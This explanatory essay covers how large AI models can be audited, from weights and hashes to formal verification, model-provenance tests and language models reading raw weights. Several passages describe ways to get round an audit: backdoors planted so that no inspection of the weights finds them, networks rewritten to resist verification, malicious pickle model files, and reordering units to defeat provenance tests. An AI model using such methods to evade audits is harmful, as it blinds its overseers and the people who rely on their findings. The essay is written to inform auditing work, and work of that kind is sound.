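# Auditing Large AI Models by Procedure, and the Limits of Auditing a Remote API

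## What an audit checks, and what there is to check in an AI model

An audit of an AI model is an independent check of a stated claim about the model, such as "this model will not help anyone build a weapon" or "this is the same model we tested in March". AI auditors borrow methods from accountants, food inspectors and software engineers, who have long practice in such checks. These methods sometimes fit awkwardly because the central object in a large AI system is a very long list of numbers, none of which its makers chose individually, rather than a set of accounts or a program that somebody wrote.

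### Weights, checkpoints and where the model runs

The numbers are the model's weights, or parameters. NTIA's *Glossary*, from the US government's telecommunications agency, defines them as numerical parameters that help determine a model's output in response to inputs. In a language model the input is text, which software cuts into small pieces and turns into numbers. The software then combines those numbers with the weights, mostly by multiplying and adding, through many layers, to produce a probability for each piece of text that might come next. The program that does this arithmetic can be short, and most of the difference between a good model and a useless one of the same design is in the weights.

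Training sets the weights by trial and correction. Take a toy model with a single weight, w, which multiplies whatever number it receives by w. Suppose w is 2, the input is 3 and the right answer is 9. The model outputs 6, which is too low. The squared error is (3w − 9)², and its slope with respect to w is 2 × 3 × (6 − 9) = −18. A negative slope means that raising w will shrink the error, so the training program raises it a little, by this rule:

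new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

With a step size of 0.01, w becomes 2.18 and the output becomes 6.54, which is closer to 9. In a large model, the training program adjusts billions or trillions of weights at once in the same way, repeatedly, on examples from an enormous body of text. Engineers choose the data, the measure of error, the layout of the model and the length of the run, but nobody chooses the values of individual weights.

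Developers save copies of a model's weights during training, and each saved copy is called a checkpoint. They usually then fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller and more selective set of examples, which produces more checkpoints. One product name can therefore cover many different sets of weights, and an auditor's finding applies to the set the auditor had. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that evaluators can also use a series of checkpoints to follow how a model's abilities change during training.

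What an auditor can check depends heavily on where the weights are. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and keep an unchanged copy, though the publisher may keep the training data and code private. A hosted model stays on the vendor's machines, and customers send it requests and receive answers over the network through an API (application programming interface). They see the model's name, the answer and a bill. The vendor may also add standing instructions, filters on inputs and outputs, and software that routes each request to one of several models. It can change any of these, or the weights themselves, without changing the model's name.

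### The four parts of an audit

An audit needs a claim, a criterion, evidence and an independent judge. The last three come from the definition in ISO 55001, a 2024 international standard, as reproduced on the European Union Agency for Railways' *Audit* page. That definition describes a systematic, independent process of gathering evidence and judging objectively how far it meets the audit criteria. The claim comes from Brundage and colleagues, whose definition includes assurance that "stated information is accurate".

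ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) allow audits against laws, published standards and an organisation's own policies, so an auditor can hold an AI developer to its own safety policy where no statute applies. The guidelines cover internal audits and customers' audits of their suppliers, as well as certification and statutory audits by third parties. Brundage and colleagues are stricter and reserve "frontier AI auditing" for third parties with deep access to non-public information, because they do not want companies to assess themselves. They also separate verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or describes something. An evaluation, such as a score on a test of dangerous knowledge, begins to function as an audit once somebody has made a claim that the score bears on and has said what score would count against it.

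A restaurant hygiene inspection is a familiar kind of audit. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, a food safety officer from the local authority inspects the premises. The claim is that the food is safe to eat, the criterion is food hygiene law, and the evidence is what the officer finds on the visit. The officer does not work for the restaurant. According to the Food Standards Agency's *Food Hygiene Rating Scheme*, the officer checks how staff handle the food, the condition of the building, and the processes, training and systems the business uses to manage safety. The resulting score, from 0 to 5, covers only hygiene, not how the food tastes. It reflects conditions at the time of the visit, and the next visit may be six months away for the riskiest businesses and two years or more for the safest.

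An inspector could also send the soup to a laboratory to examine the product, or watch the cook and read the refrigerator's temperature log to examine the process. Without entering the kitchen, the inspector could examine performance by counting how many diners fall ill over a year. A clean bowl on Tuesday is weak evidence about Wednesday's soup, the temperature log may be made up, and the count reveals a problem only after diners have fallen ill.

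The need to feed astronauts safely led the food industry to shift its effort from testing finished products towards controlling how they were made. NASA's *How the Moon Landing Led to Safer Food for Everyone* recounts that in the early Gemini programme the food team tested finished products and destroyed batch after batch when it found irregularities. According to Food Safety Magazine, manufacturers had to test so much food that little was left to eat. For Apollo, NASA and the food company Pillsbury instead identified each point in production where a hazard could enter, set a control there, measured it often and kept careful records. Jenny Scott of the US Food and Drug Administration told NASA that inspectors once saw only the conditions on the day of their visit. They still "poke and sniff", but records now give them a better picture of whether a plant is consistently in control. Scott was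 cautious about how much the change had helped, because detection of outbreaks improved over the same years.

Testing uses up astronaut food but not an AI model, so an auditor can ask the same model a million questions. Even a million good answers are only a sample, because there are far too many possible questions to try. The case for examining process therefore applies to AI too, but for a different reason. The weights correspond to the soup, the training data and records to the kitchen, and the model's answers in use to what happens to the diners.

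### Three kinds of access

How much of this an auditor can examine depends on the access the developer gives. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes three main kinds of access.

| Access | What the auditor receives | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Queries and answers only | Run sets of test questions; search, by hand or automatically, for inputs that produce bad outputs |
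| White-box | Weights, internal states, gradients and the ability to fine-tune | Compute attacks from the gradients; look for concepts in the internal states; fine-tune the model to bring out dormant abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, source code, training data, deployment details, internal test results | Trace a fault to the data or to a decision; aim tests at likely weak points; judge the developer's fixes |

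Gradients are slopes like the −18 in the toy example. An auditor who has them can calculate which small change to an input would push a model furthest towards failure, while an auditor who can only query the model must guess or estimate it. The calculation is harder for text than for images because a word cannot change by a tiny amount, but Casper and colleagues describe several methods for doing it.

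Sycophancy, the tendency to pander to a user's views, illustrates the difference between black-box and white-box access. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model answers differently when users say they are conservative or liberal. With black-box access, the auditor can compare answers to many paired questions and find cases of pandering, but can support a claim that the model never panders this way only by collecting more examples. With white-box access, the auditor can also train a classifier to tell from the model's internal states which politics the user announced. If no such classifier could be trained, that would be stronger evidence that the model cannot pander in this way, because it would lack the information to do so.

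Outside-the-box access differs in kind from the other two. An auditor who has every document but cannot query the model cannot test it, and one with only the weights may never learn that the people who rated its training examples all came from one narrow group. Other kinds of access fall between black-box and white-box. In grey-box access, the auditor gets some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each word. In what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, the auditor can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy the weights. The glossary of Brundage and colleagues puts training data under white-box access, while Casper and colleagues count it as outside the box.

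Brundage and colleagues report that most third-party evaluations are black-box. Casper and colleagues consider black-box access insufficient for a rigorous audit. But when Google lobbied the European Union in 2021, it maintained that methods such as input and output testing would always be better than direct access to source code.

### How programmers check code

Software engineers have spent decades learning to check source code, the text that programmers write and computers carry out. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016), a law review article by computer scientists and lawyers, divides the methods into static analysis, which examines the code without running it, and dynamic testing, which runs it and observes what happens.

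An auditor can learn a lot by reading a program's code. If a line sends every payment above 10,000 pounds to a manager, the auditor can see the threshold and which amounts are worth testing on either side of it. Reading works less well when the program's behaviour depends on things outside the code, such as the time of day or the version of a library, which is shared code that many programs use. The same line can have a very different effect with another version of the library.

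Running the program deals with some of this, but covers only the inputs that somebody tries. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, roughly 18 billion billion. At a billion tests a second, testing them all would take about 585 years. Programmers therefore split code into modules, test each one separately, and use their knowledge of the internals to pick revealing cases. Kroll and colleagues also cite H. G. Rice's theorem that, for any non-trivial property of a program's behaviour, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has that property. The theorem does not rule out proofs about particular programs, and Kroll and colleagues urge developers to design software so that such proofs become possible.

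Programmers usually check a program by comparing it with the earlier versions they have kept. A standard tool lists exactly which lines a change adds or removes, so a reviewer can read twenty new lines instead of the whole program. The programmers then rerun their saved tests to see whether the change broke anything.

Code can still be hard to understand, even for specialists. Kroll and colleagues call inspection of source code "a very limited way of predicting" what a program will do. Their main example is Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, a free library that hundreds of thousands of web servers used to encrypt their traffic. One OpenSSL feature let a computer check that a connection was still alive by sending a short message, stating its length and asking for the same message back. The code did not check the stated length against the real one. An attacker could send a few characters, state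 a length of thousands, and receive whatever was next to the message in the server's memory, which might include passwords and encryption keys.

According to Schneier on Security's *The Human Side of Heartbleed* (2014), a German graduate student working as an unpaid volunteer wrote the faulty lines in 2011, and a British consultant approved them. The lines were released in March 2012 and remained in the public code until April 2014. Accounts differ on why nobody noticed the error. Schneier on Security blames neglect, saying that thousands of large companies used the code and none took the time to review it. Kroll and colleagues write that the code did receive significant expert review, and that the best commercial tools for finding this class of error missed it because the code's structure differed subtly from what the tools' designers had anticipated.

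The technology scholar danah boyd (2016), in *Transparency ≠ Accountability*, treats Heartbleed as proof that publishing complex code does very little for accountability. That somewhat overstates the case, because both reading the code and testing it did reveal the flaw, though two years late. Neel Mehta of Google found it by reading OpenSSL line by line, which he called "laborious auditing" in a remark quoted in ForAllSecure's *The Fuzzing Files*. Within days, researchers at the security company Codenomicon found it independently with a fuzzing tool, which feeds a program malformed inputs, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Diary of a Heartbleed*. Publishing the code made it possible for outsiders to read it, but someone still had to do the reading.

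Machine learning adds another difficulty because a training program's source code specifies only how the model is trained. A reviewer of the toy model's code would find the rule for adjusting w but not the value training produced, 2.18.

### What a hash proves

People who rely on an audit of a file need to know that they have the same file the auditor examined. They can check this with a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from the whole file. SHA-256, one of the methods in NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), a US government specification, always produces a 256-bit hash, whether the file is a short text or a model with a trillion weights. Any change to the file will almost certainly change the hash, and finding two different files with the same hash is computationally infeasible. If an auditor publishes the hash of the checkpoint they examined, anyone who downloads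 the model can compute its hash and check whether the two match.

A matching hash proves only that the file is the same, not that it is any good. Kroll and colleagues mention the Juniper NetScreen line of network security devices, in which a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a special input sets off, went undetected for years despite expert review. A customer who checked the hash of an affected release would have found that it matched the maker's copy, because both contained the backdoor. A mismatch also doesn't prove that a model behaves very differently, since rounding every weight slightly to save memory changes the hash entirely but may barely change the model's behaviour.

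A hash also requires a file, which the customer of a hosted model does not have. That leaves three questions about any large model. The first is what an auditor can learn by inspection, which means reading the weights or measuring the model's internal states as it runs. The second is what an auditor can learn from procedure, which means evidence of how the developers made, tested and released the model, and of whether they followed rules they had announced beforehand and applied them the same way in every case. Kroll and colleagues call this adherence to rules procedural regularity. The third is how much of either remains possible when the model runs on someone else's machine.

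## Why weights cannot be read the way source code is read

An auditor with white-box access can open the file of weights and look at every number in it. In one sense nothing is hidden, because the weights and the short program that uses them determine the probabilities the model computes for any input. Many people nevertheless think that reading the file is of little use in an audit. Their argument has four steps:

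1. People can review source code because other people wrote it in separate parts, with names that record what each part is for.
2. Weights have no such parts.
3. What any one weight does depends on the other weights and on the input.
4. So reading the weights does not tell a reviewer what the model will do.

Each step is roughly right but needs some correction, and the corrections affect how much the conclusion rules out.

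### Names and parts in source code

Suppose a car park charges £2 an hour, with a maximum of £18. A programmer could write the rule in one line, charge = min(2 × hours, 18), where "min" picks the smaller number. A reviewer can see the hourly rate and the cap, and can tell from the name "charge" what the line is for. If the owner raises the cap, the programmer changes one number and a reviewer can tell why.

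Good programmers also make code easier to check by using assertions and invariants, both of which Kroll and colleagues describe. Assertions are conditions in the code that stop the program if they are false, such as "the charge is never above £18". Invariants are facts about a program's behaviour that hold for any input. The invariants a program ought to have make up its specification, and a reviewer can check the code against that.

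Names can mislead. Entrants in the Underhanded C Contest, which Kroll and colleagues mention, write code that looks innocent to other programmers but does something malicious, such as miscounting votes. Names and parts therefore give a reviewer only a first idea of what the code does and where to check it. That is still a great help, because a reviewer worried about the cap knows which line to test.

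### A parking meter in six numbers

A small neural network can do the same job. It has one input, the number of hours, and two hidden units, which carry out the steps between input and output. Each hidden unit multiplies the input by a weight and adds another number, known as a bias (biases count as weights here). It then applies a rule called ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. The network multiplies each unit's result by an outgoing weight and adds the two together:

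charge = 2 × ReLU(1 × hours + 0) − 2 × ReLU(1 × hours − 9)

The meter accepts whole hours from 0 to 10. For stays of up to nine hours, the right-hand unit outputs 0 and the driver pays £2 an hour. At ten hours, the left-hand unit adds £20, the right-hand unit subtracts £2, and the driver pays £18. The table compares this network, A, with two others.

| Network | Unit 1: weight, bias, outgoing weight | Unit 2: weight, bias, outgoing weight | 5 hours | 9 hours | 10 hours |
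|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0, 2 | 1, −9, −2 | £10 | £18 | £18 |
| B | 0.5, −4.5, −4 | 4, 0, 0.5 | £10 | £18 | £18 |
| C | 1, 0, 2 | 1, −9, −20 | £10 | £18 | £0 |

Network B differs from A in all six numbers, yet it charges the same for every stay. Network C differs from A in only one number. It charges correctly for stays of up to nine hours but charges nothing for a ten-hour stay. A reviewer who compared the files line by line, as programmers do with code, would find six changes in the harmless network and one in the faulty one.

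The £18 cap does not appear anywhere in network A's file. It results from the −9, the 2 and the −2 together. The −2 has no effect on stays of up to nine hours, and if the −9 were a −4, the same −2 would produce a cap of £8. Lines of code depend on each other and on the input in a similar way, because a line that applies only when "hours > 9" does nothing otherwise. But in code the condition is usually written in words next to the line it controls.

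Anyone who has followed the example can now read network A, so dependence between weights does not make reading them impossible. But the reader had only six numbers to interpret and knew in advance what the network was for.

### Many files, one function

Network B is network A with its units swapped and rescaled. Swapping does not change the output because the network adds the units' results, and the order of addition does not matter. Rescaling works because multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. If a unit's incoming weight and bias double, its result doubles too, and halving its outgoing weight cancels the change.

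A layer of n hidden units has n! equivalent orderings, where n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1. Ten units have 3,628,800 orderings, and fifty have about 3 × 10⁶⁴. For a network with several layers, the total is the product of the counts for each layer. Rescaling adds infinitely many more equivalent versions, since the scaling factor can be any positive number.

Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026) proved in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* that, for several common kinds of ReLU network, these are the only two symmetries within a broad mathematical class that preserve the function for every setting of the weights. Particular networks allow more, especially if their size can change. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) describes adding a unit with arbitrary incoming weights and an outgoing weight of zero, or duplicating a unit and halving the outgoing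 weights of both copies.

Language models also have symmetries in attention, the mechanism they use to relate each piece of text to the others. Attention scores each pair of pieces using the product of two tables of weights. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) point out in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* that many different pairs of tables have the same product, much as 6 × 4 and 3 × 8 both make 24.

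Symmetry means that a position in the file has no fixed meaning. An auditor who knows what unit 7 does in one model cannot expect unit 7 to do the same in a separately trained model. But this is a fairly weak reason to call weights unreadable, since programmers can also rename variables and reorder functions without changing what a program does. An auditor could even turn network B back into A by rescaling each unit until its incoming weight is 1 and then sorting the units by bias. This removes the false alarm, but the auditor still has to work out what the numbers do.

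### One unit, many concepts

The labels in a model's file usually record which layer each weight belongs to and what kind of arithmetic it takes part in, but no label identifies the weights used for medical advice or for lying. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a typical language model as a stack of blocks, each with an attention part, which mixes information between pieces of text, and a feed-forward part, which transforms each piece separately. They think people can usually interpret attention directly, because it shows which pieces of text the model is relating to each other.

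Large models mostly use distributed representation, in which each concept is spread over many hidden units that each take part in many concepts. Weights would be much easier to read if each unit stood for one concept, because an auditor could then find the unit for "explosives" and see what it connects to.

Suppose a layer has four units and represents each concept by switching on two of them. Units 1 and 2 together mean "Paris", 3 and 4 mean "tax", 1 and 3 mean "dogs", and 2 and 4 mean "chess". Unit 1 is on for both Paris and dogs, so it has no single meaning, and nobody can find Paris by looking at one unit. Using pairs lets the layer represent more concepts than it has units, since four units have six pairs and a hundred units have 4,950. But some combinations of concepts can be confused, because a text about Paris and tax switches on all four units and so does a text about dogs and chess.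 This does little harm if few concepts come up at once. Units in real models take many values rather than just on and off, and a concept may involve far more than two of them.

Ladner and Althoff call the units in the feed-forward parts of language models "densely entangled and polysemantic", meaning that each unit responds to inputs that are unrelated to each other. Researchers have built tools, such as sparse autoencoders, to separate the concepts mixed together in these units. Reviewers need such tools because the concepts that matter to them do not match the parts in the file.

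### A trillion numbers

The most obvious difference between the parking meter and a large model is size. A person reading one weight per second without stopping would need about 31,700 years to read a trillion weights.

A computer that reads a billion numbers a second can read a trillion weights in about 17 minutes, so the main difficulty is knowing what to look for and working out how the numbers combine. A computer can search a million lines of code for the word "password" in moments, but a file of weights has no equivalent word to search for.

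The number of possible activation patterns also grows far faster than the size of the weight file. Each ReLU unit can be on or off for a given input, so n units have up to 2ⁿ patterns. Checking every pattern of 50 units at a billion per second would take 13 days. Checking every pattern of 100 units would take about 40 trillion years, even though the file describing them is tiny.

### Proving what a network will do

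However, researchers can sometimes prove how a network will behave by using programs that read all of its weights. This is called formal verification.

A verifier can prove that network A never charges more than £18 for a stay of up to ten hours. Once it has determined which units are on, only simple arithmetic is left. Up to nine hours, only unit 1 is on and the charge is 2 × hours, which is at most £18. Above nine hours, both units are on and the charge is 2 × hours − 2 × (hours − 9), which is always £18. This proves the claim for every length of stay, including fractions of an hour that nobody has tried. If the verifier were run on the claim that longer stays never cost less in network C, it would find that the charge above nine hours is 180 − 18 × hours, which falls as the hours rise, and it would report the ten-hour stay as a counterexample.

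In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. An auditor can quickly check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, but no known method for finding one is fast in every case. Their method saves time by considering a unit's on and off cases separately only when it has to, because many units don't matter for a given property. They applied it to 45 prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLU units. They proved, for example, that the networks always report no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away. Earlier specialised tools could handle only very small networks, such as those with 10 to 20 hidden units.

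Verifiers have improved a lot since then, and an annual competition has compared them since 2020. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported on 25 sets of problems and still called the verification of neural networks an open problem. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, repeated that judgement after a competition with 30 sets. Both competitions included an image classifier with 138 million weights, which was the largest network in 2026. These are some of the 2026 problems:

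| Network | Number of weights | What the verifier tries to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers for chatbot safety | About 4,000 | Rewordings of a sentence keep the same label |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | About 13,000 | The advice is suitable for given ranges of position and speed |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same when pixels change very slightly |
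| Networks for databases and video streaming | 33,000 to 37 million | Errors stay within bounds, or a larger input gives a larger output |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same when chosen pixels change |

The winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up settled 3,108, and its makers had an AI coding agent write it over two months. So computers are now good at both writing and running programs that read weights. These programs are not always right, however. The organisers counted 94 of the fourth-placed tool's answers as wrong or missing a valid counterexample.

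These results do not carry over easily to large language models. The vision transformers have the same general design as language models but are deliberately shallow and narrow. The sentence classifiers deal with text, and one recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. But a separate language model first turns each sentence into numbers, and the verifier does not examine that model.

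*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a related method to the whole of GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million weights, about one eight-thousandth as many as a trillion-weight model. The method checks whether the model's next word would stay the same under tiny changes to the numbers that represent the input. For one small size of change, it certified 40 per cent of the inputs. These certificates are not quite proofs, because they rely on a safety margin that the researchers chose by experiment. A smaller margin raised the figure to 54 per cent but made some of the certificates unsound. Ladner and Althoff state that verifiers do not yet scale to a full language model, so they check one layer at a time.

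Some properties also cannot be proved because they are false. No verifier could prove that synonyms don't affect GPT-2's predictions, because when Ladner and Althoff replaced a single word in its input with a synonym, its prediction for the next word changed in 21 per cent of cases.

A verifier also requires the claim in mathematical form, usually as ranges for the inputs and inequalities for the outputs. "The label stays the same" is easy to write this way, but many of the claims that matter most in an AI audit are not. For example, nobody has a formula that picks out every text that would help someone build a weapon, so even a faster verifier could not check that a model will never produce one.

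Weights can also be deliberately made harder to analyse. Relusplitter, a tool that supplied some of the competition's problems, rewrites a network as an equivalent one on which the same property is harder to prove. It was built to provide better tests for verifiers, but a dishonest developer could use the same method to obstruct an audit. Shafi Goldwasser and co-authors proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant some backdoors that no efficient method can find, even with full access to the weights. An auditor may still catch a careless attacker by searching the weights, but a search that finds nothing does not rule out a backdoor.

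### Is ordinary code any better?

In theory, neural networks are easier to check than programs in general. Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever finish, and Rice's theorem rules out a general method for checking what programs do. Network A, however, always finishes after a fixed number of steps, and so does a single pass through a language model. A general method for checking ReLU networks therefore exists, though it may be hopelessly slow.

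In practice, code is easier to verify than weights because programmers can write it so that its properties can be proved. Kroll and colleagues note that some programming languages make the Heartbleed error impossible, and that aviation engineers use related techniques to ensure that guidance software never crashes.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this can make them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues give figures for six image classifiers trained in this way. Two of them, trained for guarantees against very slight changes to the pixels, sorted small pictures into ten categories with 84 and 85 per cent accuracy. For two others, trained for guarantees against changes four times as large, accuracy fell to 57 and 58 per cent. Verification was still slow, and the competition's winning tool exceeded the limit of 1,000 seconds per task on 2,994 of 60,000 tasks across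 all six networks.

A different objection is that auditors do not need to read the mechanism at all. Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, calls it a category error to describe a computer system as a pure black box. People build a system for some purpose and decide that it is good enough to use. Outsiders can ask for their reasons, check whether those reasons hold up, and measure what the system does. If a system still seems opaque, Kroll attributes this to choices by the people who control it.

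One of Kroll's examples is a credit model that learns to favour well-dressed borrowers. Nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy, so a reviewer should reject the model regardless of how it works internally. In another example, journalists at ProPublica studied COMPAS, a system that rates how likely arrested people are to be arrested again. They compared its ratings with what happened later and found that it wrongly rated black people as high-risk nearly twice as often as white people.

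This is a good argument for examining design and outcomes, but it does not refute most of the case that weights cannot be read like source code. Kroll concedes that learning technologies are "difficult to understand at a mechanistic level". The argument also works best for a system with one job. A reviewer can judge a credit model against its purpose, but people use a chatbot for thousands of tasks that its developers never listed. A secret backdoor will not appear in the design documents, and it will not affect outcomes until somebody uses the trigger.

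### Nothing, or not enough?

An auditor who has the weights file can still learn from it. They can count the weights, see how the layers fit together and confirm that the file is the one somebody else tested. They can also run the model on any chosen input, prove narrow properties of small networks, and look for patterns in the raw numbers, as some researchers have done successfully.

No known method turns the weights of a large language model into a reliable account of how it will behave on inputs that nobody has tried. Better tools may weaken this claim over time, though not for the backdoors that Goldwasser and her co-authors described, unless the cryptographic assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. For now, an auditor who has only read the weights could certify that this is the same model that was tested in March, but not that it will never help anyone build a weapon.

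## What has been learned by reading raw weights

People have learned a good deal from weight files without running the models. Some of these findings are facts about the file that anyone can check. The rest are judgements about how the model behaves, which are much less reliable.

### What the file gives away

A hash shows whether two files are identical, and the layout of a file shows the model's architecture and size. A file with tables of 128 × 64, 64 × 64 and 64 × 18 weights, plus 64, 64 and 18 biases, holds a network with 128 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and 18 outputs, with 13,586 weights and biases in total. An auditor can compare this with the developer's description of the model, but the layout does not show what the inputs and outputs stand for.

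A weight file can also contain a program. For years, users of PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, usually saved models in Python's pickle format, which stores the numbers along with instructions for rebuilding the data. Loading the file runs those instructions, so an attacker can include a command that takes over the computer of anyone who opens the model. In February 2024 the security company JFrog reported finding about a hundred malicious models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. Scanners can catch many of these by listing the instructions without running them. Hugging Face also developed a format called safetensors, which holds only numbers and a description of their layout. A safetensors file can't carry a hidden program, but its weights can still contain a backdoor.

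### Whether one model descends from another

If a company downloads a model, trains it a little more and publishes it under a new name, the file's hash changes completely. But the extra training usually changes each weight only slightly, so the new weights still resemble the old ones. Models trained from scratch start from different random numbers and don't have this resemblance.

In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI used a test of this kind to accuse Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. The test computes the standard deviation, or spread, of the weights in the attention part of each layer, then checks how closely the two models' figures rise and fall together from layer to layer. A perfect match scores 1, and Pangu and Qwen scored 0.927. Reordering the hidden units would not have disguised the match, because it does not change the spread. Huawei's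 Noah's Ark Lab denied that it had made Pangu by further training another company's model.

The score could not settle the dispute because a correlation does not give the probability that two models share an ancestor. A judge would need to know how often unrelated models score as high as 0.927. Such models may well have similar patterns if their developers used similar designs and training methods.

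*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Sally Zhu and co-authors, 2025) describes a test that does give a probability. It relies on the fact that a layer's hidden units can come in any order. An auditor measures how closely each unit in model B resembles the unit in the same position in model A, then repeats the measurement on 999 copies of B, each with its units in a different random order. If B's developers started from scratch, unit 7 in B is no more likely than B's other units to resemble unit 7 in A, so the real B has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching A more closely than all 999 copies do. If B descends from A, it will almost always match more closely. The researchers tried their tests on all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair.

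A copier could defeat this test by reordering the units before publishing. Zhu and co-authors added a second test, which first matches up units that respond alike. It works even if the units have been reordered or the architecture changed, but unlike the first test it doesn't give an exact probability, and the auditor has to run both models. Proof that one model descends from another doesn't establish whether the original licence allowed the copying or what the new model has learned since.

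### Statistics that predict performance

Researchers have also used weights as data to predict other properties of a model. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews this field. According to *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* (Atkinson, 2024), much of the earlier work tried to recover a network's training settings or predict its performance.

In 2020, Thomas Unterthiner and co-authors took a large collection of small image classifiers and trained a program to predict each one's accuracy from simple statistics of its layers, such as the mean and variance of each layer's weights. *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) reports an R² of 0.98 or more for these predictions. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.

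This is an impressive result for a program that never sees a picture. But it had many similar networks to learn from, and Kabra and colleagues note that nobody has verified whether the weights of large language models are as informative. Predicted accuracy is also a single number, so an auditor could learn from it that a classifier is bad, but not which pictures it gets wrong.

### Naming the game

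*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh et al., November 2026) reported that a general-purpose language model could say what a small network does by reading its weights as text. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the network's 17,253 weights, with no tools, and asked which game the network played. Astra correctly answered Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at bricks, with 99 per cent confidence. It also named the other three games correctly. The researchers call reading, repairing and writing weights in this way "weight-space programming".

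The task was easier than it sounds because every weight in the first layer corresponded to a known square and a known kind of object. Each network saw a 10 × 10 board with separate inputs for the player, moving objects, rewards and obstacles, and the prompt labelled these inputs. If the player never visits a square, training leaves the weights for the player at that square small. In Breakout, the large weights for the player form a row along the bottom, where the paddle moves. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, turned the first layer into a picture with three lines of Python and argued that a person could name at least three of the games from the picture.

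Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute in London repeated the test in a three-day sprint, described in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game in 12 of 12 attempts. When the researchers shuffled the weights within each table, both fell to chance, so the models were using the numbers. Willison (2026) had some success with a much smaller open-weight model, described in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*. In the Turing group's larger trial, that model was right in 50 of 132 attempts, against 17 of 116 with shuffled weights.

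The group then trained networks on three games that Astra could not have seen in this form. One was Whac-A-Mole, where moles pop up in nine holes. The player hits a mole by standing on the right square and choosing the "do nothing" action. Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three runs. An earlier network had learned to use only six of the holes, and Astra found those six. But Astra got the rules wrong, answering that the player collects moles by stepping on them.

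In another game the player is an asteroid falling towards a spaceship that shoots at it. Astra described the moving hazards and the target on the bottom row, but it did not report in any of three runs that the ship fires the hazards, and it called the game Frogger each time. It did better once, in one of three runs on a shooting game where the player never leaves the middle row. There it inferred that the "up" and "down" actions must fire shots, since they had strong weights but did not move the player. Astra mostly recovered where things are on the board but missed what the actions do, which is what an auditor would most want to know.

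Some networks are much easier to read. Takehi and colleagues had found that Astra can also write a network's weights directly, without training, and the Turing group asked it for one that plays Breakout. Opus 5.5 and Astra then each translated the weights back into Python without running the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions the group tested. In the Breakout network that Astra wrote for the original study, only 815 of 20,486 weights are not zero, and the units in the second layer work like on/off switches. Ordinary training uses nearly all the weights and spreads the computation across them. So weights can be as readable as code if their author builds them like code, and the difficulty described in the previous section comes largely from training.

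### Reading and remembering

A reader of raw weights may also answer correctly from prior knowledge of popular networks. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tested this by giving Opus 5.5 all of the roughly 125,000 weights in each of several image classifiers, again with no tools. Some of the classifiers had been trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known public set of small pictures in ten categories. In the standard numbering, categories 0, 1, 8 and 9 are vehicles and the other six are animals.

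Opus named CIFAR-10 with 90 per cent confidence in one case and 92 per cent in another, based partly on a real pattern in the last layer, where outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 differ from the rest. Ahmed then renumbered the outputs so that this group, the vehicles, was at 2, 4, 5 and 7. Opus found the group in its new place but still named the categories in the standard order, so it misidentified every pair of categories it interpreted. For example, it read the outputs for automobiles and trucks as deer and horses. A reader of the weights who had worked out which image features the network detects would not have needed the standard order.

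Ahmed also shuffled the weights within each table. Opus still guessed CIFAR-10, now with 45 per cent confidence, and did not detect the scrambling. Another network classified satellite images with 99.57 per cent accuracy. Opus described it as a classifier of animal photographs and labelled its output for trees "frog".

Opus was better at arithmetic. It correctly estimated that one network's training had stopped after about three updates, using running averages stored in the file and PyTorch's usual settings. The results show that naming a famous dataset is weak evidence of having traced a network's workings. They do not show that Opus could never trace them, because Ahmed ran most of these tests only once, and following 125,000 weights without a calculator may be too much for any reader.

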